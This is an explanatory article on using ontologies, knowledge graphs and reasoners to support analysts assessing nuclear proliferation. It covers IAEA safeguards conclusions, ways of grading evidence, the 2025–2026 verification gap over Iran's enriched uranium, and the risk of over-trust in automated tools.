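# Ontology-based AI for assessing nuclear proliferation: reliability, auditing and over-trust by analysts

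## What is being judged, and what an ontology adds

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states that lack them. Governments assess the danger country by country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear work, does the same within a narrower mandate. The evidence is a mixture of inspectors' measurements, satellite pictures, trade records and secret reports, and it rarely all supports the same conclusion. Ontology-based assessment is an attempt to do part of the reasoning in software. Experts describe, in a form a computer can process, how states produce nuclear material and what traces the work leaves. Analysts add facts about a country, and the software derives what follows. Such a system is called decision support because it informs a human judgement without formally making it.

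People who ask whether a country is "going nuclear" usually conflate three questions. The first is about capability, whether the state could make material fit for a weapon. The second is about activity, whether it is making such material now or doing other nuclear work that it failed to report. The third is about a decision, whether its leaders have resolved to build a weapon. A yes to one does not settle the others. A state can have the capability for decades without deciding to build a weapon, and leaders can decide long before their engineers can build one. A state can also hide nuclear work simply to keep the option open.

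### The two routes to weapons material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element, differing in mass) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly in gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders connected in series called cascades. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. The IAEA (2025) classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards, and weapons programmes have generally enriched it to about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, so an enrichment plant is good evidence of capability but doesn't show much else on its own.

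Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium-fuelled reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel among waste products so radioactive that workers must handle the fuel from behind heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. A state that has reactors but no way to reprocess therefore has only part of what it needs to produce separated plutonium. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to make new reactor fuel. Japan has built both enrichment and reprocessing plants under IAEA inspection.

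A formula for proliferation risk can easily mix separate questions. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed one that relates the risk to three terms: the probability *L* that a state will choose to proliferate along some path, the probability *P* that it will succeed on that path, and the consequences *C*. A full assessment sums over all possible paths, and a motivated state keeps finding new ones. *L* depends on motivation and intent, which the committee expected analysts to need intelligence information to assess. It also depends on technical capability, as does *P*, so capability enters the sum twice. No term represents what the state is doing today. The formula is a forecast, whereas an inspector's conclusion is a finding about a past year. A system that feeds one into the other without marking the difference will produce a number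 that nobody can interpret.

### What the IAEA concludes, and what it leaves open

The IAEA partly answers the question of activity through safeguards, the measures by which it verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its Statute tasks it with ensuring that the materials and facilities in its care are not used "to further any military purpose". In practice, its powers in each country come from that country's safeguards agreement.

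Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude one. The state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declared accounts using measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within one month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

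Checking declared accounts does little to find a plant that a state has not declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections under comprehensive agreements, which were designed around declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to acquiring a nuclear weapon despite these inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, attributes the 1997 Model Additional Protocol to the discovery of Iraq's programme, South Africa's admission that it had built and dismantled a secret one, and North Korea's refusal to cooperate. Under this supplementary agreement, a state reports more and opens more places to inspectors. Its "complementary access" provision allows inspectors to enter a location at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear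 News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

Baker reports no known major failure of the system that combines a comprehensive agreement with the protocol. That is encouraging, but a programme that inspectors missed and nobody else exposed would not appear in that record. The agency also has help finding hidden sites. Baker describes national intelligence services, which have satellites and spies, passing it tips when they choose to.

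The agency uses all this material in what it calls state evaluation, a continuing assessment of whether everything it knows about a state is consistent with the state's obligations. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Director General calls a comprehensive evaluation of this sort essential to ascertaining that there are no indications of undeclared material or activity. An ontology-based system would support this evaluation, or the equivalent assessment inside a government.

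The agency publishes its conclusions once a year. In 2025 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's 2025 safeguards statement, gives most of the counts below. The European Union cited the same figures of 75 and 63 to the agency's Board of Governors.

| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
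|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
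| Comprehensive agreement with an original-text small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| NPT member without nuclear weapons and with no agreement in force | 3 | None; outside the 190 |

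A small quantities protocol exempts states with little or no nuclear material from most routine safeguards, and its original text restricts the agency so much that the agency cannot reach a credible conclusion. The item-specific agreements cover only named plants and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan, as Nuclear Engineering International notes. The voluntary offers come from the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

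The rows for states with agreements add up to 189, with one state missing, evidently Iran. In a joint statement with three other governments, the UK government (2026) said that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

The top row is the "broader conclusion", the only one that covers undeclared activity. The IAEA counted 75 states holding it, the same number as in 2024. It gave no assurance that hidden work was absent in the other 107 states with comprehensive agreements. This does not imply suspicion, since many of those states have hardly any nuclear industry and the evaluation of others is unfinished. A database of these conclusions must therefore keep "the agency has not concluded that there is nothing hidden" separate from "the agency suspects that there is something hidden".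 The broader conclusion is also not proof that a state has no undeclared work, because it rests on finding no indication of any. Its strength depends on how hard the inspectors looked and what access they had.

Iran also shows how far the agency will go towards the question of a decision, and where it stops. In its assessment of 31 May 2025, the IAEA judged that three undeclared locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi reported uranium particles at the three locations and said that the agency could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, a finding it referred to again in a later resolution (IAEA, 2026). According to the European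 Union (2026), Iran had completely suspended its cooperation by September 2026.

None of this is a finding that Iran's leaders have chosen to build a weapon. Grossi's sentence describes the state of the evidence. The governments on the Board, not the inspectors, make the legal finding of non-compliance. Intelligence services look for the orders, conversations and plans that would show whether leaders have decided to build a weapon, and governments act on what those services report. No body officially judges capability; the agency learns a great deal about it from declared plants, but its annual conclusions are about what became of the material.

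### Facts, a rule and a reasoner

An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject, their relations and the rules that hold among them, written so that software can reason with it. One for the nuclear fuel cycle might contain kinds such as *building*, *centrifuge cascade* and *state*, and relations such as *houses* and *stands in*. A knowledge graph is a store of particular facts linked according to the ontology. Suppose that it holds these three:

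1. Building B houses a centrifuge cascade.
2. Building B stands in State S.
3. Building B is missing from State S's declarations to the IAEA.

The ontology has a rule: if a building houses a centrifuge cascade, stands in a state and is missing from that state's declarations, then the state has a possible undeclared enrichment plant. In symbols, for any building *b* and state *s*,

houses_cascade(*b*) ∧ stands_in(*b*, *s*) ∧ missing_from_declarations(*b*, *s*) → possible_undeclared_enrichment(*s*, *b*)

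A reasoner is software that applies such rules to the recorded facts and adds the facts that follow. Here it matches B and S to the variables and adds that State S has a possible undeclared enrichment plant at Building B, which no analyst had entered. Researchers have built such a reasoner for the nuclear fuel cycle, and it can use one inference to make another.

The attraction is that an analyst can inspect the reasoning. She can list the three facts and the rule behind the result, trace each fact to its source, and remove the one she doubts to see that the conclusion no longer follows. She can also challenge the rule. It yields only a *possible* plant because centrifuges also separate isotopes of other elements for medicine and industry. An expert had to think of that and include the word "possible". Without it, the reasoner would have derived an undeclared enrichment plant, and the proof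 would still have been logically valid.

A worse mistake would be a rule that infers "has decided to build a weapon" from "undeclared enrichment plant". The software would apply it just as mechanically. But in an ontology, somebody has to write the leap from activity to decision as an explicit rule that others can find and delete, whereas in a prose assessment it can go unstated and unnoticed.

A statistical classifier works from past cases instead. Its designers collect examples with known outcomes, describe each by a set of measured features, and use an algorithm to find the weights that best separate the outcomes. A simple classifier multiplies each feature of a new case by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An analyst can see exactly how much each feature contributed to the score, but not why the feature should matter, and for a large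 neural network even the contributions are usually approximations. Designers also have few examples of proliferation to work from. The National Academies committee found very limited data on how states proliferate, partly because they do it in secret and partly because so few have done it.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues. It may give a good answer to a question about Building B and a clear explanation, but it generates the explanation by the same process of prediction, so the explanation does not necessarily describe the computation that led to the answer. If the model cites documents, a reader can check whether they contain what the answer attributes to them. One sensible approach is to use a language model to extract candidate facts from reports and a reasoner to draw the inferences, although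 if the model misreads a report, the error enters the graph looking like any other fact.

An ontology's visible reasoning can make its conclusions look more objective than they are. The National Academies committee looked at frameworks in which experts score a fuel cycle on a fixed list of attributes and then combine the scores. It warned that this procedure may "give the impression of objectivity often associated with a model" while masking how much depends on the experts. An ontology's rules are also expert opinion, and a proof that the conclusion follows from the rules does not show that the rules are good. Some policy makers the committee consulted disliked frameworks that reduce a complex problem to a single value, and feared the results would bind them. That fear was reasonable, because automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, can lead people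 to let a tool decide for them even when it is formally only there to support their decisions.

### A missed programme and a false accusation

An assessment can miss a weapons programme or report one that doesn't exist, and both have happened in Iraq. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while a weapons programme went on elsewhere. Missing a programme can allow a state to acquire nuclear weapons and lead its neighbours to start programmes of their own. It can also make later misses more likely. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* explains that the broader conclusion lets the agency move a state to "integrated safeguards", which streamline its verification work there. This is a fair reward for an honest state, but if the conclusion is mistaken, the agency may reduce inspections where they are needed.

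In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American-led search teams later found no revived programme. Analysts had underestimated Iraq once before, so they had strong reason to err towards overestimating it. Even when a false accusation doesn't lead to war, it can bring sanctions on a population or drive a cooperating state to shut inspectors out. It also makes the next warning, which may be true, harder to believe.

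No setting of a system removes both errors, because a lower threshold for raising an alarm means fewer misses and more false accusations. The trade can at least be explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the programme exists, *M* the cost of missing it and *A* the cost of accusing wrongly. Accusing has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pM*, that is, when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

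The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Choosing *A* and *M* is a political judgement that engineers have no authority to make, and governments will differ over it. The harm from an error also depends on what happens after the alarm. Asking a state to explain a purchase, or requesting complementary access to a building, does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a modest probability justifies it. Sanctions need a much higher probability, and an air strike needs a higher one still. A builder who gives the system a single alarm level is therefore assuming a single response, and ought to find out first how the analysts' superiors intend to respond to an alarm.

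## Collecting and grading the evidence

An analyst has to estimate a probability before she can compare it with a threshold, and she bases the estimate mostly on evidence that other people collected. The basic unit of evidence is the indicator, an observable sign that makes it more likely that a nuclear activity is taking place, such as a purchase, a building or a trace in a sample. Nearly every indicator also has an innocent explanation. Kinds of evidence differ in how they can be wrong and how quickly they go out of date, and software that stores all of them as plain facts loses those differences before it applies any rules.

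### Declarations and material accounts

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement sends the IAEA accounting reports on its nuclear material and design information on its plants. These documents record what the state declares it has, where, and in what form, but they cannot establish that it has declared everything, because the state writes them.

Inspectors check the accounts with a balance over a fixed period:

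*MUF* = *B* + *I* − *R* − *E*

Here *B* is the opening stock, *I* is material received or produced, *R* is material removed, and *E* is the closing stock as inspectors measure it. The result, "material unaccounted for", would be zero if every instrument were perfect. It is rarely zero in a working plant, because material clings to pipes, scales drift, and clerks copy figures wrongly. A plant that measures a tonne of uranium to within 0.3% can be 3 kg out with nobody at fault. A gap is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless it is well outside the measurement error, and a balance near zero shows only that the declared material adds up.

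A missing declaration can also be innocent because it may not be due yet. Under the original version of a reporting requirement called Code 3.1, a state normally submitted design information at least 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) treats as contrary to Iran's agreement. The rule in the previous section that flags a centrifuge building missing from the declarations therefore also needs to check which version binds the state and whether that version's deadline has passed.

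Builders outside the agency will rarely see the accounts. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints a safeguards text that forbids the agency to publish or pass on what it learns, with narrow exceptions for its Board, for staff who need the information, and for releases to which every state directly concerned agrees. Much of what outsiders get comes from reports to the Board that the Board later derestricts or someone leaks. Those reports mostly concern countries already in dispute with the agency, so an outside database will contain a lot about Iran but little about almost any other country.

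### Inspections, cameras and seals

An inspection establishes that a particular item was in a particular place on a particular day. Inspectors use cameras and seals to keep that finding valid afterwards. A tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes cameras in spent fuel stores, seals on reactor components that reveal tampering, and monitoring systems that send their data off site. As long as the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can rely on their earlier count. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, later footage cannot restore it, and someone has to measure the material again.

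Many breaks are harmless, such as when a power cut stops a camera or a maintenance crew damages a seal. Inspectors can also miss things, since they see only the rooms they enter and measure only some of the items in them. How long their findings stay useful depends on the material. The agency's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium also covers separated plutonium, but it allows three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These intervals are also sensible expiry periods for findings in a knowledge graph.

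In 2025 the IAEA conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per place. An older fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society reports that 3,011 verifications took 13,612 days in the field, or about four and a half days each. The effort is spread very unevenly. Before June 2025, for example, inspectors worked in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

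### Environmental samples

Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles and measure their isotopes. These environmental samples can show that someone handled uranium of a given enrichment, even after the equipment is gone. An older count from the American Nuclear Society lists 481 environmental samples and 487 samples of nuclear material. If that split still holds, about half of the 1,000 samples collected in 2025 were environmental.

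Inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone how it reached a site. They found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, and Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts. In 2005 the IAEA judged that the evidence tended, on balance, to support this explanation for most of them. Laboratories can also contaminate a sample, and anyone with access to the site or to the cloth used to collect the sample could in principle plant a particle. The agency guards against this by sealing samples and sending portions to several laboratories.

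Uranium particles can remain for decades after the work that left them, so a sample taken last month may be evidence about the 1990s. The particles from Iran's three undeclared locations point to the programme that ended in the early 2000s, and the IAEA's assessment of May 2025 found "no credible indications" of an ongoing one, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes. A system that dates those particles by when the swab was taken will place the programme about twenty years too late.

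### Satellite images

Images show construction, damage and traffic, and since June 2025 the IAEA has had to rely on them for most of Iran's nuclear sites. In March 2026 it saw damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Earlier that year it saw vehicles regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been moving the uranium, but they might equally have been clearing rubble or bringing guards to work. The agency responded by asking to inspect the tunnels. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the activity's "nature and purpose" without access.

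An analyst can misread a roof or a shadow in an overhead image, and a state can build decoys to mislead analysts. Images circulating online may be fabricated or carry a false date, so a record should point to the provider's original file. Buildings remain in place for years, but an observation of traffic is out of date within hours.

A lack of visible activity is informative only where activity would have been visible. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). His statement is evidence against large repairs at those sites but has little bearing on work elsewhere.

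### Trade records

Customs and shipping records can show that one company sold another a certain item on a certain date. Most items of interest are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons-relevant uses, so the buyer usually has an ordinary purpose, such as making semiconductors or running a hospital. The records may be false, because traffickers set up front companies and forge documents. Accurate records also mislead when software merges two firms with similar names or treats two spellings of one firm's name as separate firms. Companies can dissolve in a month, so a machine tool may remain useful for decades after its buyer no longer exists.

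The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) report *Signals in the Noise* is the best-known attempt to work through such records in bulk. Over two years, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American non-profit that traces illicit networks, combined publicly available information with machine learning and network analysis. Network analysis maps dealings between companies, so a company with a clean record can stand out because of its partners. In a baseline study of more than four million records, machine learning identified 50 new leads for further review. Automated data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours, and it helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities identified through these approaches to an export control list.

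Cutting four million records to 50 leads is useful because a small team can investigate 50 companies properly. The quality of the leads is harder to judge, since the executive summary by NTI and C4ADS does not report how many leads failed review or how many known traffickers the method missed. The ten listings are encouraging, but officials may have used the project's own findings in deciding them, in which case they are not independent confirmation. A supplier who unknowingly sold to a trafficker will also look suspicious in a network. The two organisations acknowledge uneven data and regional differences in trade patterns, but still suggest that evading detection may one day be impossible, which these results do not support. A knowledge graph should label a company from such a list as a "lead" and link it to the underlying records, and no rule should treat it as an established procurement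 agent.

### Scientific publications

A paper shows that named people at a named institute understood a subject well enough to publish on it, and co-authorship can reveal links that institutes may not publicize. Papers are mainly evidence of capability rather than intent, because most research in nuclear physics is done for reactor design, medicine or curiosity. Authors exaggerate, and databases mix up people who share a name. Papers also often appear a year or more after the work was done. Expertise goes out of date slowly, but an author's listed employer may be wrong by the time of publication.

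A lack of publications can also be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred a secret programme. But an individual author may stop publishing because he has retired or lost his grant, so a sudden stop across a whole field is better evidence than one physicist's missing papers.

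### Information from other governments

Intelligence services can supply information that inspectors will not find on a routine visit, such as an undeclared address, an internal document or a conversation about intentions. The agency usually cannot question the original informant and may not learn who it was. Two governments can also pass on the same defector's story as if they had separate sources. Analysts who multiply probabilities as if the two reports were independent then count the same evidence twice and can greatly overstate its strength.

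Documents can be forged, like the letters about uranium from Niger that formed part of the case against Iraq, and a genuine document may describe a proposal that nobody carried out. Informants have their own motives. The Business Times reports that the US State Department has offered US$20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work, which will attract people who need money as well as people who know something. Iran objected that the bounty could tempt inspectors into spying, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, assured Iran that the agency would try to protect confidential information. Human reporting can also become outdated quickly. Someone who left a programme in 2019 has first-hand knowledge only up to 2019, even if the report is dated later.

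### Four fields for every piece of evidence

Intelligence services have long graded reports with a letter for the source and a number for the content, a scheme often known as the Admiralty code. Its top mark for content, 1, traditionally means that other sources confirm the report. That folds independence into credibility, and a rumour can earn a 1 by travelling widely. A better record for this work has four fields, which analysts fill in separately:

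- **Source reliability**, from A for a long accurate record on this subject to E for a record of falsehood, with F where nobody has a basis for judging. F is not a bad mark.
- **Credibility of content**, from 1 where direct measurement supports the statement to 5 where better evidence contradicts it, with 6 for no basis. The grader should do this without seeing who supplied the report, if that is practical.
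- **Independence**, scored as original, partly derived, wholly derived or unknown, with a link to whatever the statement derives from.
- **Date**, which really means three dates: when the event happened, when somebody observed it, and when the report appeared. An expiry date tells the software when to stop treating the observation as current.

Reliability and credibility are best recorded as separate grades, because a single score hides which one is low. Suppose an analyst rates each from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. A trusted source with a strange story gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and so does a dubious source with a likely story. Someone who sees only the 0.36 cannot tell whether to check the story or look for a better witness. Separate grades also make corrections easier. If a source turns out to be a fabricator, one change to its reliability grade updates every report from that source, whereas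 a merged score can't be split back into its two parts.

People skip the independence field, but it is the most important one for public reporting on Iran. In November 2026, The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* carried the same central finding as The Business Times, and four governments then quoted it in a joint statement. The three articles and the statement all drew on a single IAEA report of 13 November, so counting them as four pieces of evidence would only add false confidence.

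### What the inspectors last knew in Iran

Israel began striking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the agency stopped its verification that day. It estimates that Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process:

| Enrichment of the hexafluoride | Uranium, kg |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
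| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |

The agency based these figures on information from Iran, its own earlier verification and the plants' operating records. The IAEA notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. A database should therefore hold the two amounts as separate entries with different evidence grades, even though the estimated part makes little difference to the total. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so the whole 60% stock amounts to about ten and a half significant quantities and the 8 kg to about a fifth of one.

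According to L'Orient Today, Iran says its aims are peaceful and that it may enrich uranium to any level it wants, while Western powers see no civilian explanation for enrichment to 60%. Both sides accept the June 2025 figure for the size of the stock, but that figure cannot settle the dispute.

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The agency assessed that the June strikes affected eight, seven of them containing nuclear material, and confirmed that 13 were unaffected. The remaining one was a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had announced it on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June but never did. The Times of Israel reports that by November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

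Inspectors lost access in stages. In October and November 2025 they made ten visits to seven unaffected facilities, and by late February 2026 they had reached every unaffected facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and verification stopped. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant on 1 June. It is the only place they have worked since February, according to the four governments' statement in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. No inspector has visited the bombed sites since June 2025. By the report of 13 November 2026, that gap had reached seventeen months, compared with a goal of one month for highly enriched uranium.

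In that report the agency said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. It called its lack of information and access a serious proliferation concern. It did not conclude that Iran had diverted anything, and it could not give the present size or location of the stock. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published a condensed version of the report, adds its own comment that this does not prove diversion towards weapons. The comment is correct, although an Iranian outlet has an obvious interest in stressing it.

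In February 2026 the agency and Western powers believed that most of the uranium had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In June Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan. These informed guesses are worth recording as beliefs, attributed to whoever holds them.

Journalists have repeatedly turned such dated or uncertain statements into present facts. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) stated that Iran "maintains" 972 pounds of 60% uranium, and further down quoted the agency as unable to provide any information on the current size of the stock. The 972 pounds are the same 440.9 kg in other units. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) had inspectors visiting Iran only once since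 June 2025, a claim that the ten visits of that autumn alone refute. Perhaps the writer took a count for the latest reporting period and applied it to the whole time. With illustrative grades, the entries might look like this:

| Statement | Source | Content | Independence | Date it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA: verified 432.9 kg at up to 60% | A | 1 | Original | Before 13 June 2025 |
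| IAEA: a further 8 kg | A | 2 | Partly derived from Iran's information | 13 June 2025 |
| Los Angeles Times: Iran "maintains" 972 pounds | B | 4 | Wholly derived from the IAEA estimate | Given as February 2026, really June 2025 |
| JNS: one visit since June 2025 | B | 5 | Wholly derived from coverage of the IAEA report | June 2025 to November 2026 |

Both news outlets get a respectable B for reliability here, and the errors show up in the other columns.

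### "Not verified" is neither "absent" nor "diverted"

The agency's November sentence contains two negatives, and software that drops either one will reverse or inflate its meaning. Let *D* stand for "Iran has diverted declared material" and *V*(*x*) for "the agency has verified *x*". The agency's position is

¬*V*(¬*D*)

The agency has verified neither diversion, *V*(*D*), nor its absence, *V*(¬*D*). Its statement would be equally true if the uranium lay untouched under rubble, if the strikes had dispersed it, or if Iran had moved it to a secret plant.

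A database should record an activity as "absent" only if someone has checked for it. In its February report the agency confirmed that, as of late December 2025, no reprocessing-related activity was ongoing at the Tehran Research Reactor or at a nearby plant for medical isotopes. On 3 November inspectors had found no indications of it at a third Tehran site. In June 2026 the agency could no longer confirm whether any was going on at the three sites. It had found no new sign of reprocessing but had lost the ability to check, so the older observations no longer established the current situation. The database should keep "no reprocessing, December 2025" as a true entry and add "not verified" for June. Overwriting the older entry would wrongly suggest that the agency had reversed its earlier finding.

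Software can mishandle the missing stock figure in at least three ways. If it reads a blank as zero, it will report that Iran has no highly enriched uranium. If it carries the last value forward, it will report 440.9 kg as today's stock, the same mistake the Los Angeles Times made. If it treats any material nobody can locate as diverted, it will report that Iran has diverted uranium based only on inspectors' lack of access.

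Denied access can itself have consequences, though. In June 2025 the Board found, consistent with Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. In September 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a draft resolution asking Grossi to report the agency's concerns to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Tabnak reports that the Board adopted the resolution on 9 September, and Hürriyet Daily News calls this the first such referral of Iran in twenty years. The Board could take these steps without finding that any material had gone to a weapon, so no rule should infer "diverted" from "referred to the Security Council" either.

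The IAEA has an equivalent category in its yearly conclusions, for states whose small quantities protocol still has the original text. Nuclear Engineering International reports that there were 15 such states in 2024. The IAEA said it was "no longer able to draw" a conclusion for them, partly because so much time had passed since its Board revised the text in 2005.

An entry of "not verified" should carry the date of the last verification and the reason nobody has repeated it. In Iran's case, the reason is disputed. The four Western governments blame Iran's refusal to cooperate. Iran, Russia and China blame the attacks and the threat of more, and hold that inspections can fully resume only once both end. The database can record each explanation as a claim by the governments that made it. Refusing access may well be an indicator, but a state under bombardment has additional reasons to refuse,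 so the software should show that context alongside the refusal. It should also link the agency's successive reports that it cannot verify the stock to the same missing inspection, because another quarterly report without access adds no new observation of where the uranium went, while the last measurement gets older.

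## Encoding nuclear knowledge so that software can draw inferences

An analyst can use a graded record to judge how far to trust a report that a company bought a certain pump. Software can't infer anything from the purchase until someone has also encoded which processes use that kind of pump and what else those processes need. Fuel-cycle experts have this knowledge, and the IAEA began to collect it systematically in the late 1990s.

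### The IAEA's Physical Model

The Physical Model is an encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle for IAEA safeguards staff. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*, describe a volume for each step of the cycle, such as enrichment, with chapters and subchapters on particular processes, such as gas centrifuges. Each process has a list of indicators, which are the equipment, materials and techniques that go with it. Agency staff and consultants rate each indicator strong, medium or weak by how specific it is to that process. For example, a component that fits only a centrifuge would be a strong indicator, while a general-purpose pump would be a weak one.

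IAEA state evaluation teams use the model to check whether their observations fit the state's declarations and to map acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain weapons material. Without a common reference, each team might map the fuel cycle in its own way, and two teams could interpret the same purchase differently.

An ontology writer can reuse much of this structure. The headings become kinds, so that *gas centrifuge enrichment* is a kind of *uranium enrichment*, and the indicator lists become relations, so that a process *uses* a material. The writer also has to state what an expert reader takes for granted, for example that the product of one step is the feed of the next. The IAEA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have already turned the indicators into a database that staff can search together with export-control lists, but the database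 doesn't draw inferences from its entries.

The ratings are harder to reuse. Uranium hexafluoride has low specificity because several enrichment processes and other fuel-cycle steps involve it, yet an inspector who unexpectedly found some would always want to know why it was there. Software that ignores indicators with low specificity would ignore the hexafluoride. Reed and Feldman propose also rating, separately, how relevant an indicator is to nuclear work of any kind and how necessary it is to the process. Necessity matters most when analysts fail to find something. Engineers can make centrifuge rotors from more than one material, so the absence of one of those materials is weak evidence against centrifuge work.

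The model also concentrates on industrial plants in operation. A machine that makes centrifuge components would not be on the operating floor of an enrichment plant, so a rule that requires both in the same place will fail. A laboratory or a half-built plant may match few of the listed indicators. An ontology copied from the model would have the same bias towards large, finished plants, but inspectors want to find hidden plants before they are finished.

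### What the US laboratories learned about building ontologies

Between May 2009 and September 2011, more than 35 people from 12 research institutions assessed, for the US Department of Energy, whether ontologies could help with nonproliferation. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation Ontology Assessment Team* (Strasburg and Hohimer, 2012), they aimed to judge how useful the technology was and to build tools that would connect the department's separate research teams on subjects such as satellite imagery and facility modelling. The programme's managers kept changing which aim took priority, and the team produced several small ontologies and demonstrations rather than one working system.

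The team often argued about where to begin. In top-down design, the builder starts from an upper ontology, which defines general concepts such as *object*, *event* and *place*, and fits specific concepts such as *centrifuge* under them. Two specialist ontologies that share an upper one can exchange data more easily, but there was no upper ontology that everyone accepted. In bottom-up design, the builder starts from a question the system must answer and defines only the concepts it needs. The team's experience supports bottom-up design. It had first tried to include as many concepts and connections as possible, and it concluded that an ontology built without a specific use has very limited value. However, bottom-up design makes it harder to join two ontologies later if their builders had different questions in mind.

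The team's dual-use example is a shipping manifest that lists high-speed valves of a type used in the semiconductor industry, which can also work in an enrichment plant. If an ontology records both uses, a search for items with a possible enrichment use will return the valves even though the manifest contains no reference to nuclear work. The builder needs to record both uses because, with only the enrichment link, the software would treat every chip factory that buys the valves as a suspect.

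The team practised on semiconductor manufacturing instead of nuclear weapons to avoid handling classified information. Its demonstration in June 2010 concerned an invented state that was planning secret space weapons with illicitly made chips. Using a substitute was a sensible way to develop the method, but the demonstration gives no evidence that the method can find a nuclear programme.

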